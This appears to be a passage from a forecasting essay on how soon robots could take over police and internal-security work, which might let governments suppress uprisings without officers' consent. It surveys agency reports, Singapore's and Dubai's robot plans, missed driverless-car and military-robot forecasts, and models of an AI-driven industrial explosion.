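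Brandão's criticism is about police who abuse their powers. Europol also leaves out what could happen if a government no longer needed the police to cooperate. Its scenarios include riots against automation, which it treats as a problem of public order and trust. It does not consider whether a government with robot police could ignore the rioters' demands, or whether human officers might have sympathised with people who had lost their jobs to machines.

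### INTERPOL and an American study

INTERPOL, which helps police forces in different countries work together, used a different method, horizon scanning, for its 2022 working paper *Scanning for the Future(s) of Policing*. Staff looked for early signs of change in reports by police, businesses and researchers, and consulted a network of futures specialists. They identified nine broad trends, including urbanisation, climate change and faster technological progress, and considered what each might mean for the police. INTERPOL invited police forces to comment on the paper.

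INTERPOL describes several ways a police force might need fewer officers. Cameras, drones and other sensors could supplement or even replace foot patrols. If driverless cars obeyed traffic rules, traffic police would have much less to do. Robots would not have to take over the work that disappeared, so a state would need fewer of them.

The paper also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that software could take over 20% to 30% of the work in police back and middle offices. This would do little to reduce a ruler's dependence on enforcers. If a fifth of a force's staff did such work (a guess for illustration), automating 30% of it would replace only 6% of the force, and few of those people would have policed crowds.

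INTERPOL expects uniformed officers to remain "the backbone of policing". In one questionnaire, it asks who should patrol the streets in future and offers the police, municipalities, other public agencies, private companies and "others" as answers, without naming machines. INTERPOL mentions the possibility of armed police drones, but mainly as something that would increase public opposition and privacy concerns.

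An earlier report by INTERPOL and UNICRI, the United Nations' research institute on crime and justice, also focuses on criminal misuse of AI and robots and on the need for police to respect human rights when using them.

INTERPOL never discusses what a government could do if its officers' consent no longer mattered. One likely reason is that its members include dictatorships as well as democracies, and its constitution forbids political activities. Its account of the benefits therefore leaves out that replacing an officer with a sensor, besides saving the police money, removes a person who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

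The American paper *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) is about rules rather than possible futures. It classifies robots by their form, abilities and autonomy, and examines four police functions: first response, the use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing. These distinctions are useful because a remotely controlled bomb disposal robot and an autonomous armed one raise very different problems. One benefit it describes is that remote control keeps officers out of danger. The four functions cover ordinary police work but not the defence of a government against an uprising.

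### Singapore's humanoids

On 30 September 2026 Edwin Tong, Singapore's second minister for home affairs, opened a research centre for humanoid robots and said that they would work alongside Home Team officers by 2028, according to *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* (Sun, 2026). The Home Team includes the police, the prison service and the civil defence force. The plan has a budget, and the robots' possible tasks include cleaning up chemical leaks, restocking ambulances, examining the scene of an explosion and searching prison cells.

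Tong said the robots would support officers, not replace them, and that people would keep the work that needs empathy, judgement and leadership. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, had similarly promised in May 2025, in *Launch of AI TechXplore*, that AI would not end the Home Team's need for "human talents".

In 2025, Sun reported in *Home Team humanoid robots to be rolled out by mid-2027* that the first robots could enter service by the middle of 2027 under remote control. From 2029, AI would operate them, with humans supervising and intervening only when necessary. The new date of 2028 could mean a delay, or it could refer to regular work instead of the first trials. The research centre opened a few months later than planned.

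The switch to autonomous robots planned for 2029 matters more for a ruler's dependence on enforcers than the first deployment. Early versions copy the movements of an operator in a special suit, so the robot does nothing if the operator refuses. An autonomous robot could keep working unless a supervisor stopped it, so its work would count towards the machine share even if the hardware had not changed. So far, none of the tasks on Singapore's list involves using force. Searching a cell comes closest, and officers can move the prisoner out first.

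The budget also suggests a modest start. The government has committed S$100 million to the centre, or less than US$80 million. Even if it spent all of this on robots at US$50,000 each, it could buy fewer than 1,600. Replacing Singapore's regular police would take at least 2,500, on the optimistic assumptions used earlier. Much of the money will also go to research, computers and training areas.

Singapore is also trying to avoid the dependence that worries Europol. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said in the speech *Opening ceremony of the Milipol Tech X Summit 2026* that the country needs AI models "under our control". The Home Team trains its own models with the French company Mistral AI, and the centre's engineers want to be able to switch between robot suppliers. Shanmugam said that attackers would target the robots, so hackers would test the systems before they entered service.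 If these measures work, a foreign supplier or a hacker will find it harder to disable the fleet.

Singapore's government is buying robots mainly because the country's workforce is ageing and limited. This makes the promise not to replace officers less reassuring over the long term. If 2% of officers left each year and robots filled their posts, the human force would be 18% smaller after ten years without any layoffs.

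Drones are closer than humanoid robots to doing internal security work. By 2025, police in Singapore commonly used them to help with crowd control at large public events, including political rallies.

### The American border and Chinese police

The US Department of Homeland Security has shown interest in humanoids for the border. This is much weaker evidence than Singapore's plan, because an agency can explore an idea without placing an order. Earlier, in 2022, the department's research arm described tests of four-legged robots from the American company Ghost Robotics, meant to help border agents patrol rough and remote land.

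Even on an empty stretch of border, someone has to detain the people a robot finds. Robots bought for a border could also be used elsewhere. A government whose border guards largely stood by, as Sheikh Hasina's did, might send its border robots to the capital.

China's national targets for humanoid robots have come from its industry ministry, whose 2023 guidelines called for mass production by 2025 and a reliable supply chain by 2027. The guidelines named guarding important sites as one possible use, but the targets are for manufacturers and do not show how many robots the police intend to buy. Police use is still at an early stage, and the traffic robots in Hangzhou leave enforcement decisions to officers. But because Chinese companies make nearly all of the world's humanoids, China's police could expand their use faster than European police if they chose to.

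### Dubai's robot target

In May 2017 Dubai's police presented a robot officer at a security fair. It was a modified REEM, a human-shaped robot on wheels made by the Spanish company PAL Robotics. People could report a crime or pay a fine on its chest touchscreen, and its cameras could send video to a command centre. Khalid Nasser Al Razzouqi, who ran the force's smart services, said that robots would make up 25% of the force by 2030. He also promised that by then Dubai would have a police station that needed no human staff, and pointed out that robots can work around the clock without taking leave.

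Dubai opened its first "Smart Police Station" later in 2017, earlier than expected. INTERPOL cites these stations as an example of how automation can give the public faster service. Visitors use screens to report crimes, pay fines or apply for documents, and can speak to an officer by video. The stations are unstaffed service counters that do not hold prisoners or send out patrols, so Dubai could open one without automating any work that involves force.

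By contrast, the force has made little progress toward the 25% target. The 2017 robot greeted visitors and answered questions, but it could not chase or restrain anyone. The 36 "robots" the force reported in 2026 were office software. If the force had 15,000 people (a round number for illustration), it would need 5,000 robots for them to make up a quarter of the combined total. Thirty-six physical robots would make up about 0.2%.

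Dubai has until 2030 to reach 25%, and it is rich enough to buy several thousand humanoids. It could also reach 25% by counting enough software or reception robots, but these would not help a government whose officers had stopped obeying orders. Any target for a robot share therefore needs to specify what counts as a robot and which tasks it must be able to do.

The same problem affects academic predictions that robot officers will be on patrol by about 2031. If patrolling means following a preset route and giving warnings, Hangzhou's robots were already doing it in 2026. If it includes stopping a suspect who runs away or fights back, 2031 would be early, since robots probably won't be able to make such arrests until sometime in the 2030s. A police force would then still have to test and buy the robots and get legal permission to use them.

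## How earlier robot and driverless-car forecasts turned out

Forecasts that machines would soon replace people in open, unpredictable settings have mostly come true late or not at all. But forecasts of what AI software could do, how many robots factories would ship and how soon drones could kill on their own have often been too conservative. A state that wanted to automate internal security would need both kinds of progress.

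### Reference-class forecasting

People who plan a project usually imagine its steps and add up the time each should take, which leaves out most of what can go wrong. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed checking such plans against the results of similar past projects. Planners of railways and bridges later adopted the method under the name reference-class forecasting, where the reference class is the set of similar past cases.

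One simple measure for such a class is a slip ratio:

slip ratio = years an event took ÷ years the forecaster allowed

A ratio above 1 means the event came later than forecast. If robot forecasts typically had a ratio of 2, a promise of robot police in eight years would become an estimate of 16 years.

It is hard to choose which class to compare a police robot with, because it belongs to several. It is a ground robot, a government purchase and a product of machine learning, and each class has a different record. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, disagree about this choice while discussing a much harder goal, AI that could maintain and expand itself with no human labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks such AI is more likely than not to exist within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within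 20 years.

Lee reasons from driverless cars and Starship's delivery robots. Six years earlier he had watched the robots carry lunches around a university and written that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Cotra replies that software limits robots more than hardware does. Broad training taught language models to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, and Cotra expects robots to learn physical skills in a similar way. The rapid gains in robot control in autumn 2026 support Cotra's view of how fast abilities can improve. Lee's examples are better evidence about how quickly machines spread once they work.

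### Robot armies

The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 106–398* (2000), the defence law for the 2001 fiscal year, set a goal that one third of the military's ground combat vehicles be uncrewed by 2015. The Army fell far short. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* quotes Heidi Shyu, then in charge of Army acquisition, who called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. Ground robots had been useful for a few jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs. The law asked for remotely controlled technology, so meeting the goal would have added little to the machine share.

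The same law set a goal for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010. The military missed that goal too, but by early 2012 about 31% of all American military aircraft were uncrewed. Most of them were small reconnaissance drones that soldiers launched by hand. A generous judge could call this a near miss, so forecasters need to define exactly what they are counting.

The Army's main attempt to build a partly robotic force was Future Combat Systems, a family of crewed vehicles, ground robots and drones on one network. The Washington Times (2003) reported that a battalion of about 700 soldiers would have the full system by the end of 2010, and another five battalions by 2015. The Pentagon cancelled the programme's vehicles in 2009, after the Army had spent many billions of dollars. Robots were only part of the problem, because the plan also replaced 70-ton tanks with 24-ton ones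 just as roadside bombs in Iraq were showing the value of heavy armour. The robots depended on the larger programme, and most of them disappeared with it.

Later plans were more gradual. Defense Daily's *Army Could Find Keys To New Robotic Vehicles In Old, Canceled Program* describes phasing in robotic vehicles over 25 years. CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, carries an account of an Army chief of staff telling senators that the service was "aggressively pursuing" uncrewed vehicles, this time linked to human-controlled vehicles.

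In January 2009 John Pike, who ran the military website GlobalSecurity.org, predicted that the US Army would field armed robots with superhuman minds within a decade. The law professor Kenneth Anderson rejected that date the same day in Opinio Juris' *John Pike on “Stone-Cold Robot Killers on the Battlefield”* (2009). He expected robots to take over jobs such as delivering supplies first, leaving humans to do the shooting. Pike's deadline passed in 2019 without such robots. Most of Ukraine's ground robots carry supplies, which fits Anderson's forecast, but in the air, machines took over much of the killing first.

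General Nick Carter, then head of Britain's armed forces, suggested in November 2020 that an army of 120,000 in the 2030s might include 30,000 robots. He was speculating, not setting a target, and the 2030s have not begun. Like Milley's forecast of a military that is up to a third robotic, or Dubai's 25% target for its police, Carter's figure could be reached by counting robots long before they did a quarter of the work.

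Other predictions cannot be scored. A database at Elon University includes a 1994 Wired article in which Gareth Branwyn asked whether police would put increasingly lethal weapons on robots, but he gave no date. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives on a remotely controlled robot. Branwyn had identified a real possibility, but we can't tell from his article whether it happened earlier or later than he expected.

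### Driverless cars

The best-documented missed robot forecasts are about driverless cars. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless ride service by 2021, and Lyft's president said that most Lyft rides would be in autonomous cars by then. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

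In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reviewed 20 such predictions by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, even late. Brooks uses a strict standard that excludes cars that call on remote staff. By a looser standard, Brin's forecast came true about three years late, in October 2020, when Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona.

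By November 2026, Waymo had about 4,500 vehicles and was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that more than 1.5 million of Waymo's September trips were in California, and that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

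DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Waymo announced almost the same number in 2018, when it said it would add up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022 and that they could make a million trips a day. It now makes about a fourteenth as many trips. Collins (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, gives an intermediate goal of 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. That looks out of reach, because the fleet grew by only 16% between June and November.

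Rare events caused much of the delay. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software could handle 99% of situations, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. If a car faces one unusual situation an hour, handling 99% of them means a failure about every four days of continuous driving, while handling 99.99% means about one a year.

Proving that the cars are safe took time too. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 100 million miles, so a short trial reveals almost nothing about fatal crashes. Researchers at RAND calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers:

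−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's cars now drive about 6 million miles a week and would cover that distance in 46 weeks. A company with a small test fleet would have needed decades.

Regulators can still stop a service that has been running for years. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after cars drove into construction zones, which the state called "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide (Digital Journal, 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*). An earlier competitor, Cruise, suspended its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors closed it the next year.

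Driverless cars also need people. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts three groups: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who instruct a car when its software can't decide what to do, and gig workers who do jobs such as closing doors that passengers leave open. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they encountered more than 7,000 dark lights in one day. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions until the company suspended the service.

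### From first demonstration to wide service

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls seeing a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. Twenty years later, a race organised by the Pentagon's research agency convinced many people that such cars were practical. The first public driverless service came 33 years after the Munich car and 13 years after the race. It took another six years to reach a few thousand vehicles, which is fewer than two for every 100,000 cars in the United States.

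A realistic trial of robot arrests, in which robots restrain volunteers who fight back, would be closer to the 2007 race, where cars had to deal with other traffic on a closed course, than to the Munich drive. The Munich car drove on a fairly predictable road, much as today's factory robots handle identical parts. If such a trial succeeded in 2030 and robots then progressed at the pace of driverless cars, the first regular police use would come in 2043 and a fleet of several thousand in 2049.

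Armies have also been slow to adopt ground robots. *An Analysis of the First Fifteen Years of the Department of Defense* (McMillan and McPhee, 2014) traces the American programme to the Gulf War of 1990–91, when troops saw drones in use and wanted something similar on the ground. It took about 35 years for any army to buy ground robots by the tens of thousands, as Ukraine now does. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes how an idea he worked on 40 years ago, now central to drones and mobile robots, took 30 years to become practical.

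War can greatly shorten the last stage. Small racing drones carrying explosives were a novelty when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and within about three years both sides were using millions a year. Brooks gives the older example of the German V-2 rocket. After more than a thousand test launches, Germany fired 3,172 of them at targets in five countries in the last eight months of the war in Europe. Neither weapon had to be safe for bystanders, and both worked by exploding, so they are poor guides to how soon a robot could arrest someone. But they show that a government in an emergency need not wait 13 years to use a machine that already works.

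Once a capable robot exists, a large state might need about four years to build a fleet. The driverless-car record points to much later dates than this suggests. Most of the delay for cars came earlier, between an impressive demonstration and a capable car.

### Tesla's humanoid and Brooks's predictions

Musk has also set targets for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. He announced it in 2021 and showed a working prototype the next year, as promised. In 2024 he said more than 1,000 would be working in Tesla's factories in 2025, and in early 2025 he raised the target to 5,000 for that year and about 50,000 for 2026. In January 2026 he told investors Optimus was still in development and not doing a meaningful amount of factory work. The 2026 target is almost as high as the roughly 54,000 humanoids that all manufacturers together are on course to ship this year. Smart Analytics Global counted fewer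 than 600 shipped by companies outside China in the first half of the year, though that might leave out robots Tesla kept for itself.

Brooks has publicly tested his own predictions against such promises since 1 January 2018, when he published dated forecasts about driverless cars, robots and spaceflight. He scores them every year. Most give a "no earlier than" date. In mid-2026 he had 19 left to judge, after judging seven early. The table shows the forecasts closest to police work.

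| Brooks's 2018 prediction | No earlier than | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Scored as correct |
| Robot that delivers a package inside a front door | 2028 | Scored as correct |
| Robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | 2028 | Scored as correct |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Open; he hopes for 2040 at the latest |
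| Expensive robot that can get around almost any US home | 2030 | Open; he expects it later |

Helping someone out of bed is probably the civilian task closest to restraining them, because both require a robot to support or control a moving human body. Brooks said in mid-2026 that no robot could reliably do even one such care task. He also predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will be unsafe near people without new kinds of mechanical systems.

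Brooks's good record is less informative than it looks. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before then, and it is correct whether the event happens in 2029 or never. In 2024, Waymo seemed to offer a service that Brooks had not expected before 2032, but he did not count this as a miss because the cars rely on remote staff. That distinction is reasonable for a forecast about autonomy, but a passenger, or someone facing a police robot, might not notice the difference.

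Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, not humanoids. But he has admitted errors in both directions. He expected electric cars to spread much faster in the United States than they have, and he did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 rocket launches, which grew by 38% a year for eight years. He calls that a very high rate for any complex technology. Forecasts of 500,000 humanoids in 2030 imply growth of about 70% a year, although over a shorter period.

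### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2014, Noah Smith forecast that drones would be able to fight people unaided by about 2034. This has largely come true years early in the war in Ukraine, where drones now cause most of the casualties and some can attack without an operator. Experts whom Human Rights Watch cited in 2012 expected fully autonomous weapons no earlier than 2032. They were also too cautious if drones that can attack without an operator count as such weapons.

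The rest of Smith's argument is still unproven. People control most of the drones in Ukraine remotely, and both armies still need infantry to hold ground. No government has yet tested Smith's larger claim about tyrannies enforced by robots. Drone killing advanced faster than Smith forecast, but it is still unknown when robots can replace infantry.

AI experts have underestimated software even more. In a 2016 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics exam for American and Canadian students. AI systems did so in 2025. In 2021, paid forecasters expected the best AI to solve about 13% of a standard set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but the best AI had solved 50% by then.

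Researchers in the same 2016 survey also erred in the other direction. They expected that in less than six years a robot would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, but no robot could do that in 2022. Mathematics seemed harder than folding laundry because few people are good at it, while almost anyone can fold a shirt. For the same reason, it may be easy to underestimate how hard it would be for a robot to handcuff someone.

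Industry analysts also underestimated how many robots would be sold, as Morgan Stanley's upward revisions and Omdia's 2024 forecast show. But few of those robots do useful work, so a forecast of useful work might have looked too optimistic over the same period.

### The record compared

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by late 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of US ground combat vehicles uncrewed | 2000 | 2015 | Missed | Above 1.7 |
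| First Future Combat Systems battalion | 2003 | 2010 | Cancelled | None |
| Pike's armed, intelligent robots | 2009 | 2019 | Missed | Above 1.7 |
| Brin's driverless cars for the public | 2012 | 2017 | Happened in 2020 | 1.6 |
| Ford's driverless ride service | 2016 | 2021 | Abandoned | None |
| Robots that fold laundry like a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Missed | Unknown |
| Waymo's 20,000 Jaguars | 2018 | About 2022 | About 4,500 vehicles in all | Above 2 |
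| Musk's million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Missed | Above 4 |
| Carter's 30,000 robots | 2020 | 2030s | Not yet due | Unknown |
| Musk's 5,000 Optimus robots | 2025 | 2025 | Missed | Unknown |
| Smith's drones that fight unaided | 2014 | About 2034 | Partly true by 2025 | About 0.6 |
| AI that matches the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | About 2050 | Happened in 2025 | About 0.3 |
| Omdia's 38,000 humanoids a year | 2024 | 2030 | Happened in 2026 | About 0.3 |

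An average of these ratios would mean little. The list consists of well-known forecasts, and people remember bold failures better than dull successes. It also favours long-range forecasts that came true early. Smith's can be scored eight years before its due date only because drones improved quickly, but a forecast for 2034 that is going to fail can't be scored yet.

The forecasters' motives explain some of the pattern. Musk, Ford and Waymo were promoting products and needed investors, customers or engineers to believe in them, while the survey respondents had less to gain from predicting an early date. But motives do not explain why the same researchers predicted dates that were too late for mathematics and too early for laundry. The task seems to matter more. Software and the production of simple machines have tended to advance sooner than forecast, while machines that must work unaided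 around people and clutter have tended to arrive later. Surveillance and lethal drones belong mostly to the first group, and arresting people or keeping control of a street to the second.

### How police robots differ from driverless cars

Driverless cars had to be at least as safe as human drivers in societies where courts, newspapers and regulators could punish mistakes. A ruler facing an uprising might accept robots that injured many bystanders, and could skip most of the testing. Such a ruler would also pay for robots that lose money, whereas Starship's growth depends on whether its delivery robots are profitable.

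China offers a rough test of how much this freedom helps. Its government faces far less pressure from courts and the press, yet Baidu, which runs one of the country's largest robotaxi services, reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025. Waymo had reached that level that spring. Chinese officials also care about road safety, so the comparison is weak evidence about a ruler who does not. It does suggest that public scrutiny was not the only thing holding driverless cars back.

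A repressive state would also face opponents who wanted its machines to fail. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire, and the company withdrew its service from the area. A police force could protect its robots better and would be slower to withdraw them, but protesters would try much harder to stop them.

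The San Francisco power cut is perhaps the closest precedent for an uprising, because it made conditions unusual for the whole fleet at once. Suppose 60,000 police robots are on duty and each normally needs a minute of remote help per hour. A thousand operators could provide it if they were never idle. If barricades, smoke and damaged sensors raised that to ten minutes, the state would need 10,000 operators on the day they were most likely to refuse. A government could instead let the robots act without help, but they would make more mistakes, some of which would leave the robots stuck or let the crowd through.

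For arrests, the record of earlier forecasts mostly widens the range of plausible dates. If robots seem likely to be able to make arrests in about 2034, roughly eight years from now, a slip ratio of 0.5 would change that date to about 2031, and a ratio of 2 would change it to about 2043. The later half of that range seems more likely, because arresting someone who resists is much more like driving through a crowded city than solving a mathematics problem.

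## How faster AI progress would bring the date forward

The dates so far assume that people keep doing most of the research, engineering and factory work. If AI took over that work, robots able to police a country could arrive much sooner. The argument for an early date has five premises:

1. AI automates AI research, so AI improves faster.
2. The resulting systems learn to control robots well.
3. AI designs and runs factories.
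4. Robots build more robots.
5. A state uses the output for coercion.

### Automating AI research

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That would be transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most human cognitive work, including research and engineering.

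Lifland and colleagues' main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving AI about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration, so they calculate that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

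These forecasters have overestimated the speed of AI progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings strongly support an earlier date for the automation of AI research. He considers them weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could still slow them down. Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. If software were the only obstacle to robot arrests, eight years of ordinary progress would then take about three or four.

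METR also tracks the time horizon, the length of task an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's original chart, it doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). ErnestScribbler varied the analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace that would shift a forecast by only about five months.

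The tasks behind this trend are mostly software tasks, and how long a physical task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a robot. A police officer can handcuff someone in under a minute, so an arrest would rank among the easiest tasks on METR's scale, but robots still cannot make one.

AI also does worse at work that is hard to score. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Policing includes both kinds of task. A computer can check whether a simulated suspect is in handcuffs, so robots could practise handcuffing millions of times. Judging whether a crowd is about to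 turn violent is much harder to score.

### Controlling robots

Better software would bring robot police closer only if poor control is holding robots back. Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that poor control is the limit. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Simple hardware can therefore do skilled work when the controller is good enough. Binder thinks that an AI able to do every remote job would also be able to operate a robot.

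He adds that machines need not work with tools designed for human hands, because engineers can redesign the tools. This is a good argument about factories but a weaker one about policing, because machines that make arrests would have to handle people as they are.

In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how much a robot's body matters. Lee stresses that human hands have many touch sensors and can apply the right amount of force. Cotra thinks robots' brains are probably the bigger problem, but would want to know whether anyone could build an excellent robotic hand for $100 million. If someone could, the remaining task would be to make it cheaply. If nobody could at any price, AI would first have to help invent one, which would take physical experiments.

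Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical work to come later than cognitive work, partly because data about physical work costs more to collect. They estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

### AI-directed factories

Davidson and Hadshar call a self-reinforcing rise in physical production an "industrial explosion". It would begin with AI directing human workers. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. The paper multiplies three rough gains:

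2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

They round this to a tenfold rise in physical output. The extra manual workers would be people whose office jobs AI had taken over. The other two gains depend on AI bringing average workers and firms close to the level of today's best. That assumption is optimistic, because some firms owe their success to better equipment or location, which advice cannot supply. With gains of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.2 instead, output would rise 2.7-fold.

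Even the smaller gain would matter for police robots, because achieving it requires no robots. The world's current supply of precision gears is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Producing 2.7 times as many gears would allow 1.35 million a year, and producing ten times as many would allow 5 million.

Lee doubts that AI could easily learn everything factory workers know. He thinks it might take decades to restart semiconductor production if everyone in the industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, because much of the knowledge exists only in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Grinding precise gears probably involves similar unwritten knowledge, but AI could draw on it by directing experienced workers.

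Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, guesses that if people ran a wartime-style effort to switch existing factories to making humanoid robots, annual output could grow tenfold each year, from 10,000 robots to a billion five years later. But he also says that wartime aircraft production rose tenfold in the first year or two and then only about doubled each year. If robot production grew tenfold in each of the first two years and then doubled in each of the next three, it would reach 8 million a year.

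Kokotajlo expects production to reach a billion robots a year within about a year if superintelligent AI directs the work and governments waive their rules. Building that many with current designs would take 2,000 times today's output of one common type of gear. A superintelligent AI might design robots that need fewer gears, but converting the plants would still take workers months. Internal security would require far fewer robots, since 8 million would exceed the largest estimate of the fleet China would need to suppress an uprising.

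### Robots that build robots

In the next stage of the industrial explosion, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would take to double.

One way to estimate how quickly factories could reproduce themselves is to compare the value of what they produce with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, so they would need about two years to reproduce that capital. Better management by AI might make them two to four times faster.

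The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that works day and night, twice as productively as an average American labourer, would do work worth about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories within weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers. They call the paper a rough research note, and its appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

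Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose a country starts with a million robots, their number doubles in the first year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The country would have 8 million robots after three years, 64 million after four and a half, and 512 million after a little over five. In a final stage, very small machines could double in number within days or weeks. Fruit flies can do so in days, so such speeds are physically possible, though engineers might not be able to match them.

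Most of this acceleration would come too late to affect a police fleet, because the first 8 million robots would take three years with or without it. A one-year doubling time is also not much faster than current forecasts. Smart Analytics Global's figures imply that humanoid shipments will double about every 16 months until 2030, without robots building robots. Shipments would take 4.3 years to grow from 500,000 to 5 million a year at that pace, and 3.3 years if they doubled annually. At this stage, the industrial explosion would therefore bring the date forward by only about a year for a large state, though it would also make growth less likely to stall.

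Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) tests the one-year figure with input-output tables, which record what each American industry buys from every other. If people consumed nothing and machine labour were free, output would have to satisfy:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is the materials that industries use up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Binder finds the highest possible g and then adds practical limits. The results below are for factories that run around the clock except for normal maintenance.

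| Limit added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (free machine labour) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building factories and installing equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 26 months |

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that reorganising production could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. He identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology, though one reader suggested that it might be advanced computer chips.

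These growth rates describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's economy mainly produces consumer goods and services, so the shift would take time. Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. He also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. An interior ministry buying robots early in the boom might have to outbid factories that could earn back the price in weeks.

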